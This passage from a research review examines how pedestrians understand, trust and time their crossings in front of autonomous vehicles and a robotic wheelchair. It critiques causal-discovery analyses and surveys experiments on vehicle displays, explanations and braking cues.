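| Danger | 2.68 | 1.91 | 1.85 | 2.25 |
| Trust | 3.25 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 3.73 |
| Relief | 3.41 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.82 |
| Hesitation | 3.23 | 2.07 | 2.02 | 2.72 |
| CIT | 3.32 s | 2.76 s | 2.82 s | 3.34 s |
| Crossing time | 1.18 s | 1.15 s | 1.16 s | 1.26 s |

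The early and synchronous messages clearly helped, but did not differ significantly from each other on any measure. They were only a second apart, and a few participants said they noticed no difference. Liu and colleagues had expected the early message to help people understand the wheelchair while leaving its behaviour hard to predict. That would have raised only one of the first two ratings, but both rose.

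The comparison with the no-message trials is less reliable because those trials always came first, and participants may have become more trusting and less hesitant through practice. The comparison with the late message is fairer because its place in the order varied.

The two samples probably overlap. The longest CIT, crossing time and time to the exit are identical in both data sets, at 6.11, 2.37 and 1.33 seconds. Three such matches would be very unlikely in separate samples, and the age range (22 to 38), payment and equipment also match. If all 18 people in the smaller study were among the 42 in the larger one, 43% of the larger study's trials had already appeared in the smaller study, and agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than a replication would be.

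Overlap would also mean that the 24 new participants had an average CIT of about 2.7 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for the original 18. Their average rating for understanding was only about 0.2 points higher, so something Liu and colleagues did not measure probably made them faster.

### The arrows in the two graphs

Liu and colleagues used bootstrapping to test how stable the arrows were. They drew trials at random from their data, with repeats allowed, until they had a new data set of the original size, then ran DirectLiNGAM on it. They did this 1,000 times in the smaller study and 5,000 times in the larger one. Each percentage is the share of these runs in which an arrow appeared.

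| Effect | Direct causes, 18 people | Direct causes, 42 people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Understanding (100%) | Understanding (100%) |
| Trust | Understanding (100%), prediction (under 50%) | Understanding, prediction |
| Danger | Prediction, trust, understanding* | Prediction, trust, understanding* (56%) |
| Relief | Understanding (72%) | Trust (100%) |
| Hesitation | Danger (80%), trust (79%), prediction (61%) | Danger, trust, prediction, understanding |
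| CIT | Prediction (84%), danger (62%), hesitation (62%) | Understanding, danger, relief, hesitation |
| Crossing time, time to exit | None | None |

*This arrow appeared in the resamples but not in the graph from the original data.

In the larger study, every arrow in the original graph appeared in at least 56% of resamples. Much of the graph matches the CDB model. Understanding leads to prediction, and both lead to more trust and less danger. Danger and distrust lead to hesitation, which delays the first step into the crossing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the overall flow agrees with their model.

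The result for relief is less stable. Its only direct cause was understanding in the smaller study and trust in the larger one. Liu and colleagues reasonably suspected that the small sample had produced the earlier result. But the arrow from understanding to relief had appeared in 72% of resamples, more often than the arrow from hesitation to CIT, and it still disappeared in the larger study. A high percentage is therefore not a reliable sign that an arrow will reappear in a larger sample.

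The direct cause of CIT also changed, from prediction to understanding. Ratings of the two correlated at 0.78 in the larger study, so it is hard to tell which one matters. This fits the weaker version of the CDB model, which doesn't need a strict order between them.

### Why would danger make people start sooner?

Under the CDB model's risk rule, people who feel more danger should start later. In the larger study, however, they started sooner when the other causes of CIT were held constant, with a direct effect of danger on CIT of −0.29. The effect was similar in the smaller study, at −0.26.

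Danger had a direct effect of −0.29 on start time and an indirect effect in the opposite direction, through hesitation. The total effect was −0.14, so the indirect effect was −0.14 − (−0.29) = 0.15. An increase of one standard deviation in danger (1.2 points on the five-point scale) made the start about 0.24 seconds earlier directly and about 0.12 seconds later through hesitation, so the start was about 0.12 seconds earlier overall.

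The simple correlation between danger and CIT was positive, at 0.19, so people who felt more danger generally started later. Liu and colleagues explain that the sign can change because a correlation involves two variables, while DirectLiNGAM takes account of several. Even using only the published correlations between danger, hesitation and CIT, the direct effect of danger is about −0.10 when hesitation is held constant. But this difference in method doesn't explain why a frightened person would start sooner. Liu and colleagues' preprint wrongly described the −0.29 as danger delaying the start, and the published version corrected this.

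More likely, a shorter CIT led to higher danger ratings, because someone who stepped out while the wheelchair was still moving had more reason to say afterwards that crossing felt dangerous. If fear had instead made people hurry past the wheelchair, they should also have crossed faster, but danger had almost no correlation with crossing time (0.03). Liu and colleagues had set DirectLiNGAM in advance to rule out any influence of walking times on ratings, so it could only show such an effect as danger shortening the CIT.

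### What the analysis assumed in advance

Liu and colleagues also fixed understanding as the starting point, reasoning that perception is mainly sensory and that comprehension is therefore the first stage of thinking about the vehicle. But DirectLiNGAM does not test whether a variable comes first when the researcher has already placed it there. Because nothing was allowed to influence understanding, its strong correlation with prediction could only be read as an effect of understanding on prediction. The 100% result therefore confirms that the two are strongly related but does not show that understanding came first.

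The analysis imposed no order on the other ratings. DirectLiNGAM placed prediction before trust, trust before danger, and danger before hesitation, which is some evidence for the later stages of the model.

The graph also fitted the data almost perfectly. The usual test of fit, the chi-square statistic, measures the gap between the correlations in the data and those the graph implies. It was 6.4 (p = 0.999), whereas the average for a correct graph of this kind is about 22. A correct graph would fit this well only about once in a thousand times. Two other standard measures, the comparative fit index (1.000) and the root mean square error of approximation (0.000), had their best possible values.

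Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may indicate overfitting, where a model matches accidental features of the data it was built from. A second graph, built from the resamples, had a more ordinary chi-square of 30.7 (p = 0.103).

The walking times are another reason to doubt the fit. Crossing time and time to the exit had a correlation of 0.80, presumably because some people walk faster than others. The analysis did not allow either time to cause the other, and no rating affected them. A graph with no link between the two times should have a chi-square in the hundreds, so the calculation presumably let them vary together or left them out.

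Even a good fit would not support the proposed order. The graph from the resamples has an arrow between every pair of the five ratings (understanding, prediction, trust, danger and hesitation), so all 120 possible orders can reproduce the same correlations. A graph that started with hesitation and ended with understanding would fit equally well. The evidence for the order therefore comes entirely from the non-Gaussian step, which is the part of the analysis most vulnerable to hidden causes.

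### The message as a hidden cause

The most obvious possible hidden cause is the type of message, which Liu and colleagues controlled themselves. It affected all six ratings and all three walking times, but it was not in the graph. Leaving it out would be harmless if the message worked only by making the wheelchair easier to understand, because it would then only explain why understanding varied. If it also affected trust or walking directly, it would be a hidden common cause.

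Crossing times suggest that the late message did have other effects. People took about 0.1 seconds longer to cross with it than with the other messages, although the graph contains no psychological cause of crossing time. Liu and colleagues' suggested explanation, reassurance, is doubtful because crossing time was almost unrelated to relief (−0.07) and trust (−0.05). People may have slowed down to read the screen, since only the late message was still on while they crossed.

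The randomised messages also provide a check on the size of the effects in the graph. Because understanding comes first in the graph, its total effect on another variable should roughly equal its correlation with that variable. People rated understanding 0.91 points higher on average with the early and synchronous messages than with the late one. If the messages worked only through understanding, that difference should produce the changes in the middle column.

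| | Expected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +0.71 | +0.83 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Danger | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| Relief | +0.37 | +0.20 |
| Hesitation | −0.72 | −0.67 |
| CIT | −0.20 s | −0.56 s |

Trust and danger changed by about two-thirds as much as the graph predicts, and relief by about half. With 42 people, some of this shortfall could be chance. But we would also expect it if people who already trusted such machines found this one easier to understand, because the correlation would then exaggerate how much trust a better explanation can create.

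CIT changed nearly three times as much as expected. Noise in the ratings of understanding could explain that gap only if it made up almost two-thirds of their variation. The messages probably made people start crossing sooner in some way the ratings missed. People may have understood the wheelchair earlier, which a single rating of how easy it was to understand wouldn't capture. An accumulation model would also predict a direct effect, because a message adds to the evidence for crossing whether or not it changes how people feel.

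### Repeated trials and five-point answers

DirectLiNGAM also treats each trial as independent, but the 504 trials came from 42 people who did 12 each, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in 89,931 quarterly records from 2,901 companies. Because a company's records resemble each other, they were worth as few as 3,645 independent observations for some measures.

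By the same kind of calculation, if half of the variation in a rating comes from lasting differences between people, the 504 wheelchair trials carry about as much information as 78 independent trials, and the smaller study's 216 about as much as 33. Liu and colleagues appear to have resampled single trials, which makes the arrows look more stable than they are. Resampling whole participants would give more realistic percentages. *Causal Discovery on Dependent Binary Data* (2024) reports that removing this kind of dependence from the data made causal discovery much more accurate.

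Liu and colleagues had enough participants to detect differences between messages, for which they calculated a minimum of 26. That calculation did not cover working out the order of nine variables.

A subtler problem is that DirectLiNGAM assumes continuous errors, while participants could choose only whole numbers from 1 to 5. *Ordinal Causal Discovery* (2022) introduces a separate method for answers of this kind. *Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2025) shows that treating such answers as continuous can make the results of another test used for causal discovery meaningless.

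Liu and colleagues checked whether their errors were non-Gaussian, and all were (p < 0.001). But with 504 trials, almost any five-point rating would pass this check. Many answers were also close to the top of the scale, and understanding averaged 4.57 after the early message. Someone who has already answered 5 can't give a higher rating, even if they come to understand the wheelchair better. Some of the non-Gaussian shape that DirectLiNGAM used to find the order may therefore come from the scale rather than from what people felt.

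The assumption of linear effects doesn't suit the CDB model either. Going from no danger to slight danger should make no difference to someone whose target risk is moderate. A linear graph can't represent such a threshold, so it can't properly test for one.

### Does trust reduce danger, or danger reduce trust?

In both graphs, trust lowers the sense of danger. Findings from other studies differ on the direction of this effect. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Kenesei and colleagues (2022) found that trust in an AV's performance lowers perceived risk, whereas Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that perceived risk lowers initial trust. Both studied whether people would accept or adopt AVs, not whether they would walk in front of one.

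Both could be right if, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the direction reverses once trust has grown. DirectLiNGAM can't detect such a change because it gives a single direction for all the trials. It also assumes there are no loops, so it can't represent trust and danger influencing each other within one encounter. Liu and colleagues could look for the reversal in their own data by comparing each person's earliest and latest trials, although each group would contain only 126 trials and the messages would differ.

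The graph also cannot support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that trust came mainly from the encounter, because prior trust was not among its nine variables. Participants who already thought well of robots might have rated the wheelchair as clearer, safer and more trustworthy, which could produce many of the same correlations. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) warns that hidden common causes can lead to false conclusions, and Jonnalagedda and colleagues point out that observational data generally can't rule them out. Asking participants a few questions about trust before the first trial would have helped.

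Liu and colleagues accept some of these limits. They worded the questions in the past tense and asked participants to describe the encounter, not how they felt afterwards, but they acknowledge that answers given after the event can't show how feelings changed during it. They also note that most participants were young Asian men (34 of the 42 were male) and that they did not correct the camera measurements for perspective or height. They plan to use methods that allow for non-linear and changing effects, and to add the messages and the vehicle's movement to the graph. They stated their aim more cautiously in the published version, changing "validate" the model in the preprint to "investigate" it.

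### An experiment that could settle the order

*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes causal discovery from observational data as still mainly exploratory, whereas researchers routinely use experiments to establish causes. To find out whether understanding produces trust or the reverse, researchers would need to change each one separately and see whether the other changes.

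Researchers could run such a test in virtual reality with a wheelchair that always moves in the same way. Half of the participants would learn what a light on the wheelchair means, while the rest would see the same light without an explanation. Half would read that a respected company makes the wheelchair, but nothing about how it behaves near people. Half would see a heavy steel frame on the front, which would make a collision look more painful but no more likely. The researchers would assign the combinations of these conditions at random.

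As in Endsley's method, the simulation would freeze without warning. Participants would then answer one question, such as whether the wheelchair is about to stop, how dangerous it feels or how much they trust it. Asking only one question per trial would prevent one answer from influencing the next.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Explaining the light raises trust | Understanding affects trust |
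| The company's reputation changes answers about whether the wheelchair will stop | Trust affects understanding |
| The company's reputation lowers danger | Trust affects danger |
| The steel frame lowers trust | Danger affects trust |

If the last two results both occurred, no one-way order of trust and perceived danger could be right. The CDB account also implies that explaining the light should change people's answers about stopping before it changes how much danger they feel. If perceived danger changed first, the order would be wrong even if every arrow in the graph represented a real effect.

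This would take far more than 42 people. Researchers would need about 350 participants, each giving one answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two halves of the sample. Several trials per person would reduce that number, but only if the analysis treated them as repeated answers from the same people.

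## Experiments that change what pedestrians understand

If people cross readily because they understand a vehicle, teaching them what its signals mean should change how they feel and how they cross. Researchers have taught pedestrians by explaining a signal or by showing it to them repeatedly. Both methods usually make crossing feel safer. The effects on trust are less consistent, and in some experiments people who understood the vehicle better were slower to cross.

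### The car park at Toyota Stadium

Liu and Hirayama give the fullest account of the car-park experiment. The 32 participants, aged 23 to 68, imagined that they had parked at a shopping centre and were walking to the lift. Each of them crossed in front of the same slow car 20 times, five times in each of four conditions, always in this order:

- **Human driver.** A dummy driver waved them across once the car had stopped.
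- **No driver, no display.**
- **No driver, with a display.** The word "ugokimasen" (it will not move) appeared when the car stopped. It blinked twice after the participant had crossed, and then the car left.
- **The same display after an explanation.**

Participants first read a document explaining that the message appears after the car has detected a pedestrian and stopped, that it means the car won't move, and that blinking means the car is about to leave. They then watched from the roadside as the car demonstrated all this, and they could ask questions. The researchers began the last condition only after confirming that participants understood.

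Before the first trial, the researchers told participants that the car would stop at the line. Participants therefore only had to work out how long it would stay, not whether it would give way.

The table gives each rating's improvement as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Adding the display | Explaining it | *p* for the explanation |
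|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to understand | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Easier to predict | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| Less danger | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| More trust | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| More relief | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Less hesitation | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Adding the display had a statistically significant effect on all six measures. Explaining the display significantly improved the results for understanding, prediction, danger and relief, but not for trust or hesitation. Prediction improved most, which makes sense because three of the five points in the explanatory document were about what the car would do next.

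### Did trust and hesitation stay the same?

The explanation may have affected trust even though the result was not significant. If people's trust scores before and after the explanation correlated at about 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.5, which includes both zero and an effect as large as the one on understanding. The result also doesn't show that trust (0.23) responded differently from danger (0.33), because the two effects are close even though only the second is significant.

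The test also excludes anyone whose score stayed the same. The published test statistics suggest that only about ten people's trust scores and about eight people's hesitation scores changed. Hesitation had little room to fall, because even before the explanation, participants hesitated about as little in front of the car with the display as in front of the human driver.

Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe had analysed the same trials in 2021 and concluded that the explanation also reduced hesitation, to the level found with a human driver. The percentages in that paper are shares of the 160 trials in each condition, so each person counts five times. The later paper's tests use one score per person, which suits repeated answers better, and they no longer show a clear improvement in hesitation. Its abstract still says that hesitation improved to match the human driver. This relies on finding no significant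 difference between the two conditions, and 32 people are too few to establish that hesitation was equal in both.

### What else the explanation changed

The results fit the idea that understanding a car and predicting its behaviour affect how much danger and relief pedestrians feel, but they don't prove it, because the explanation did more than clarify a message. Participants also learned that the car detects pedestrians, which is a reason to trust it whether or not they can read the display, and they watched it behave safely in the demonstration. Having just been taught what the car was communicating, they may also have felt awkward saying it was hard to understand.

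The fixed order is a bigger problem. By the last condition, participants had already crossed safely in front of this car 15 times, so practice could have produced some or all of the improvement. Liu and Hirayama acknowledge that order may have affected the results. They chose this order because they wanted a familiar baseline first and worried that people who had seen the display would think it was broken when it was missing. The explanation also had to come after the unexplained display for the same people to experience both. But a second group could have done the last five trials without the explanation, and comparing the two groups would have isolated its effect.

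Two comparisons in the table suggest that trust doesn't simply follow understanding. Adding the display improved understanding about one and a half times as much as explaining it did, but improved trust three times as much. Perhaps people took the display as a sign that the car had noticed them, even if they weren't sure what the word meant. Relief also rose twice as much as trust after the explanation, which fits poorly with the causal graph from the larger wheelchair study, where trust was the only direct cause of relief. With so few people, though, that difference could be due to chance.

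### Slower walking

Liu and Hirayama also measured walking speed from video, from one second before the car stopped to three seconds after. Participants averaged 296 pixels per second before the explanation and 281 after it, a drop of 5% (*p* = 0.025). Technical faults destroyed the videos of five people, leaving 27. The degrees of freedom in the speed tests correspond to only 16 people, and Liu and Hirayama don't explain what happened to the other 11.

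People who understood the car better walked more slowly. Liu and Hirayama suggest that participants hurried in front of the human driver out of consideration, and that after the explanation they felt relaxed enough to take their time. Consideration can't explain the difference between the two conditions in which the driver's seat was empty, but relaxation might.

Alternatively, participants who had learned that a message would confirm the stop may have started late because they waited to read it. Before the explanation, they were walking at 336 pixels per second one second after the car stopped. After the explanation, they reached about that speed 0.2 seconds later, and they reached a speed about 25 pixels per second higher 0.4 seconds later than before. The gap in speed stayed at about 30 pixels per second from 0.6 to 1.6 seconds after the stop, then fell to 12 at 1.8 seconds, although it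 grew again to 24 by the end. A late start would explain the sudden narrowing better than a leisurely pace would.

Practice and tiredness could also have slowed the participants. Liu and Hirayama rule these out because walking speed didn't differ significantly between the first condition and the last. But the difference was 20 pixels per second (*p* = 0.066), larger than the difference of 15 that they attribute to the explanation.

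They also predicted that people would walk more consistently once they understood the display. Of the four conditions, the standard deviation of walking speed was lowest after the explanation at 16 of the 21 moments they measured, but highest after the explanation between 1.4 and 1.8 seconds after the stop. They didn't test whether any of these differences were statistically significant.

At the moment the car stopped, the standard deviation was 129 with the human driver, then 124, 121 and finally 106. Walking was therefore already becoming more uniform before participants received any explanation, though the last drop was the largest. The standard deviation also combines differences between people with differences between one person's trials, so it could fall because participants became more like each other, even if no individual became more consistent.

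### Explanations given at random

Randomly choosing who gets the explanation avoids the problem of order. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in virtual reality with 32 people, who crossed two lanes in front of cars that shared information with each other. The nearest AV projected a red crossing onto the road while the far lane was risky and a green one once both lanes were safe. Only some participants learned beforehand how the system worked. Tran and colleagues expected the informed participants to trust the system more and use it more efficiently, but prior knowledge only slightly influenced what people thought of it. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

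A more recent experiment found larger effects. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) describes a strip of light along the bottom of the windscreen. When the car gives way, part of the strip brightens and moves towards the side where the pedestrian is standing. Fifteen participants watched a three-minute video explaining this, and another 15 didn't. Everyone then met cars with and without the light in virtual reality, and half of the cars drove past without slowing.

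Participants pressed a button to show that they felt safe to cross. The light made them press 0.48 seconds sooner without the video and 1.35 seconds sooner with it. When the car had no light, the video made no reliable difference, so it probably didn't just make people bolder.

They also rated safety and trust from 1 to 7 after each encounter. The figures below, calculated from the published model, are the points the light added to each rating.

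| | Trial 1 | Trial 3 | Trial 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, with video | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Safety, without video | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Trust, with video | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trust, without video | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

This is better evidence that understanding a signal can increase trust than the car park study provides. The untrained group caught up within a few encounters, so the video mainly saved time. In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Learning a simple directional eHMI*, Janssen, Alam and colleagues likewise conclude that the video sped up early interpretation and that people can learn the signal without it.

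The table does not show that most of the video's immediate effect on trust came from lower trust in cars without the light. According to the same model, on the first trial, people who had seen the video trusted the car with the light only about 0.2 points more than people who hadn't, but they trusted the car without the light about one point less. The two groups may have differed by chance. It is also plausible that people who had learned to expect a light from a car that is giving way became suspicious when a car slowed down without one. If so, teaching people about the displays would have a drawback on streets where only some AVs have them.

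The experiment has other limits. The researchers told participants to press the button when they believed the car was yielding to them, so the presses measure recognition at least as much as willingness to walk. The analysis allowed for differences in how early people pressed, but not in how strongly they responded to the light, which probably makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is. A separate seven-question measure of trust in the vehicles, taken at the break and at the end, showed no effect of the video. A lesson may change how far people trust a car in one encounter without changing their general opinion of it.

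### Learning without an explanation

In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022) tested how quickly people learn what a car's signal means without being told. Forty people each made up to 144 crossings in the Leeds simulator, in a gap between two cars. The second car slowed down in half of the trials, and in half of those it also gave a signal. One group saw flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to let others go first. The other group saw a new signal, a slowly pulsing cyan band around the windscreen.

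The table gives the average crossing initiation time in front of cars that slowed down, calculated from the published results. This time was measured from when the first car had passed.

| | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights group, no signal | 3.3 s | 2.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Headlights group, signal | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Light-band group, no signal | 2.6 s | 2.6 s | 2.3 s |
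| Light-band group, signal | 2.6 s | 2.3 s | 2.1 s |

The headlights brought crossings forward from the first block, by about a second overall. The light band had no effect in the first block, which included 12 trials with the signal, but afterwards brought crossings forward by about a quarter of a second. The evidence for even this small benefit is weak, because when Lee and colleagues analysed the 12 combinations of speed and gap separately, the band made a significant difference in only one.

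The signals differ in how early people notice them, as well as in familiarity. People noticed the headlights when the car was 31 metres away and the band when it was 28 metres away. At these speeds, they noticed the headlights roughly 0.3 seconds earlier, which is too little to explain most of the headlights' advantage.

The headlights group (first row) had no signal to learn, yet still became 0.8 seconds quicker over the session. Lee and colleagues attribute this to people learning how the cars moved, but getting used to the simulator could have had the same effect. Either way, researchers who gave everyone the signal and compared early trials with late ones would have mistaken this improvement for learning what the signal meant.

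The signals barely affected how safe people said they had felt. On a four-point scale, the average was 3.38 with the headlights and 3.36 without them. Because people chose when to go, the headlights could still have changed how risky crossing felt at a given moment. If they brought perceived risk below people's target risk sooner, people would cross earlier while feeling about as safe as usual.

### Three days of practice

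People learn to cross streets over years, so a single session may miss a lot. Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, tested 21 people in three sessions within five days. A real car with a hidden driver approached at 20 km/h and either stopped or drove past. Participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross. Three discovered the hidden driver and one dropped out, which left 17.

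Each session began with training on the AV's roof lights, but feelings of safety improved more for the ordinary car, which had a visible driver and no lights to learn about. When the AV gave way, people felt safe for 80% of the measured approach in the first session and 86% in the third, which was not a significant rise (*p* = 0.087). For the ordinary car, the figure rose significantly, from 70% to 84%. If the training mattered most, the AV should have shown the larger improvement. The ordinary car always came first in each session, so people may have been getting used to the task during those trials.

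When the vehicles drove past without slowing, participants felt safe for just under half of the approach in every session, so practice didn't make them bolder in general. They seem to have learned something specific about vehicles that stop.

In *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues (2024) measured understanding directly. Twenty-four people in Germany crossed a virtual street on three days within a week, sometimes in front of AVs with a pulsing light on the bumper. Between the first day and the third, average understanding rose from 3.74 to 4.11 out of 5, and perceived safety rose from 1.77 to 2.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. Trust was higher with the light than without it, but trust did not change significantly over the three days.

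People waited longer on the pavement when the light was there than when it wasn't. Over the three days, their waiting time increased with the light but decreased without it. They may have learned to wait for the signal, as participants in the car park perhaps did. Understanding a vehicle better can therefore delay a crossing, particularly if people have learned to expect a clearer sign, so an early start doesn't prove that someone has understood.

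### Understanding or habit?

Practice could teach people what a signal means, and they could use that knowledge to decide whether to cross. It could also create a habit, so that people start walking in response to the signal without thinking about what it means. The CDB model describes the first process, whereas a habit would skip most of the model's stages.

Existing results don't separate the effects of habit and belief. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 35% of pedestrians, after repeated experience with a reliable signal, stepped out when it appeared on a car that wasn't slowing. Either habit or a reasonable belief that the signal was accurate would explain this.

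The speed of learning suggests that people understood the signal rather than formed a habit. The light strip began to help untrained people by the third trial, and a video helped others before they had any practice with it. Habits usually take much longer to form. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues estimated that everyday habits people were trying to form, such as drinking water with lunch, took a median of 66 days to become automatic. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five laboratory experiments in which extra training failed to make people's responses more habitual. A few dozen virtual crossings are therefore unlikely to create a strong habit, though years of seeing drivers flash their headlights might.

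Researchers could change what a signal means after people have learned it. Participants in virtual reality would practise with two unfamiliar light patterns, one for a car that will stop and one for a car that won't. The cars would brake early, late, gently or hard, so that nobody could rely on a familiar movement. Researchers would tell half of these participants the meanings at the start and let the other half work them out. A separate group would practise with the same cars without lights, to measure how much people improve just by getting used to the task.

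The researchers would then announce that the two patterns had swapped meanings. People who cross because they understand the signal should switch at once. People who cross from habit should sometimes step out at the pattern that used to mean "stopping", especially when they are in a hurry or counting backwards. They should do this even though they can correctly say what the pattern now means if the simulation freezes. Repeating the test after one day and after several weeks of practice would show whether pedestrians start by understanding a signal and later stop thinking about it.

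## Whether people act on the vehicle's message or on its motion

People who know what a vehicle's signal means may still ignore it and watch how the vehicle moves. In cognition–decision–behaviour (CDB) models, a message works by making the vehicle's intention clear, so its effect depends on what the pedestrian takes it to mean. In accumulation models, a message adds to the evidence from distance and braking. The two types of model make similar predictions when a car signals and brakes together, but their predictions differ when the message is false or meant for someone else.

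| | CDB model | Accumulation models |
|---|---|---|
| Message and motion agree | People cross sooner, mostly when the motion alone was unclear | People cross sooner, mostly when evidence from the motion builds slowly |
| Message and motion conflict | People who believe the message cross, and people who notice the conflict look again | The two cues pull in opposite directions and the stronger one wins |
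| Message is for someone else | People cross only if they think it is for them | The message adds the same evidence whoever it is for |

The earlier example, with a threshold of 1, explains the first row. If evidence from motion builds up at 0.5 per second, a signal that adds another 0.5 per second cuts the wait from two seconds to one. If it builds up at 2 per second, the same signal only cuts the wait from 0.5 seconds to 0.4.

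Suppose, in the same illustration, that the AV 30 metres away flashes its headlights but keeps its speed, so that its message and motion conflict. Without noise, the evidence for crossing peaks at 0.09 and then falls, so the pedestrian stays on the kerb. For the pedestrian to step out, the flash would have to add 1.2 instead of 0.5. An accumulation model can therefore fit people who obey a false signal, but only by giving the signal much more weight.

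### When message and motion agree

The eye-tracking experiment in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* measured how much time a display saves. Sixty people watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h and pressed a key when they would cross. After three seconds, the car either drove on or began to brake, stopping five seconds later. Some versions had a driver and others had an empty seat, sometimes with a text label or a radar unit on the roof. One version had the label, the radar unit and a grille display that showed a pulsing pedestrian symbol when the car was giving way.

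With the symbol, people decided to cross after 7.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.6 or 8.7 seconds for every other version. They also rated the car's message as clearer, at 8.7 out of 9 compared with 7.1 to 7.5.

The symbol appeared at three seconds and the car stopped at eight. On average, people went about half a second before the car stopped, more than four seconds after the symbol appeared. Without the symbol, they went about half a second after the car stopped. They don't seem to have treated the symbol as permission to cross, but it probably let them skip a last check that the car had stopped.

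When the car drove on, it displayed a flashing icon instead. The icon raised the clarity rating from about 5.8 to 7.4 but had no significant effect on when people crossed. The researchers take this as a sign that motion matters more than the display, but the evidence is weak because in 92% of these trials people crossed after the car had passed, and the display could not change when it passed.

In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) tested whether a message helps more when braking is difficult to interpret. Their 23 participants watched videos of a car slowing from 50 km/h and swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed. Depending on the video, the car braked gently throughout, braked late and hard, or began gently and then kept up a fairly high speed before braking hard. In half of the videos,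 it displayed "please cross" in green Chinese characters.

The message made more difference with the two harsher styles than with gentle braking. Participants said the mixed style first suggested that the car was giving way and then made them doubt it. The message also lowered anxiety and perceived risk, and narrowed the gaps between the braking styles. Both the CDB model and accumulation models predict this pattern. To tell the models apart, the researchers would have had to measure understanding separately and check whether it accounted for the drop in anxiety.

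*Automated vehicles in urban traffic*, a virtual reality experiment in which people could walk, tested six styles of approach. It also found that pedestrians started crossing clearly sooner when the car signalled, whereas the distance at which the car began to brake had mixed effects.

Surveys suggest that most people would still want to see the vehicle slow down before they cross. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, asked 153 people what they would do at a zebra crossing without traffic lights as a fully automated vehicle approached. They then asked again about a vehicle with a text display, a pedestrian symbol, a speedometer, an "automated vehicle" label and a loudspeaker. The number who would cross immediately rose from 1 to 13, and the number who would wait for the vehicle to slow or stop fell from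 104 to 84 (55% of the sample).

Everyone answered the question about a vehicle without a display first, and nobody saw a moving vehicle, so these figures are a rough guide at best. Still, 13 people said they would cross as soon as they saw a vehicle with a display, before its motion had given them any reason to.

### Slowing down, but for whom?

A car can brake for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, put 30 people in a virtual street with a queue at a red light 34 metres further on. Participants could cross between two cars approaching at 48 km/h. When the gap opened, the second car was 40 metres away and began to brake. In 24 of every 30 trials it stopped for the pedestrian. In the other six it braked more gently to join the queue, and would have reached the pedestrian's path at about 27 km/h.

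The two manoeuvres look alike at first. After one second, the car that is going to stop is about half a metre further back than the other and 3 km/h slower. Whenever the car braked, it flashed its headlights, showed a pulsing light band or gave no signal, depending on the block of trials. The signal was the same in both manoeuvres, so it did not indicate whom the car was slowing for. Nobody told participants what it meant.

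Many people crossed as soon as the gap opened, and many others waited until the car had almost stopped. The table covers the people in between, who started crossing while the car was 6 to 39 metres away and it was still unclear what the car would do. The figures are shares of all trials.

| | Car stopping for the pedestrian | Car slowing for the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 21% | 11% |
| Light band | 21% | 7% |
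| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Without a signal, people crossed about twice as often when the car was stopping for them as when it was not, so they could partly tell the manoeuvres apart from motion alone. When the car flashed its headlights, they were more likely to cross in both cases, but still crossed about twice as often when it was stopping for them. The flash therefore did not help them tell the manoeuvres apart.

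The flashing headlights also led some participants to cross in front of a moving car. The 29 people in the analysis had 14 collisions, 11 of them while the headlights were flashing. Only five people were involved, and 13 of the collisions came in the first two of the three blocks, so the problem was neither widespread nor lasting. Lee and colleagues excluded a thirtieth participant, whom the car had hit in 17 of 18 trials.

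An accumulation model fits the results for braking and headlights well. Each encouraged crossing, and the effect of the headlights did not depend significantly on why the car was slowing. The model fits the light band result less well, because the band came on at the same moment as the headlights but had no clear effect. The most likely reason, as in the earlier Leeds experiment with these two signals, is that only the headlight flash was familiar as a sign of giving way, even though the Highway Code does not allow drivers to use it that way. If so, the weight of a cue depends on its meaning, which is the part of the process that the CDB model describes.

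### A message from the next lane

On a wider road, a message can be true and still be dangerous to follow. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross two lanes of AVs in virtual reality while a headset tracked their gaze. The AVs drove at 14 km/h, four seconds apart, and only those in one lane gave way. Some AVs displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed their own action ("Braking" or "Driving"), and others had no display.

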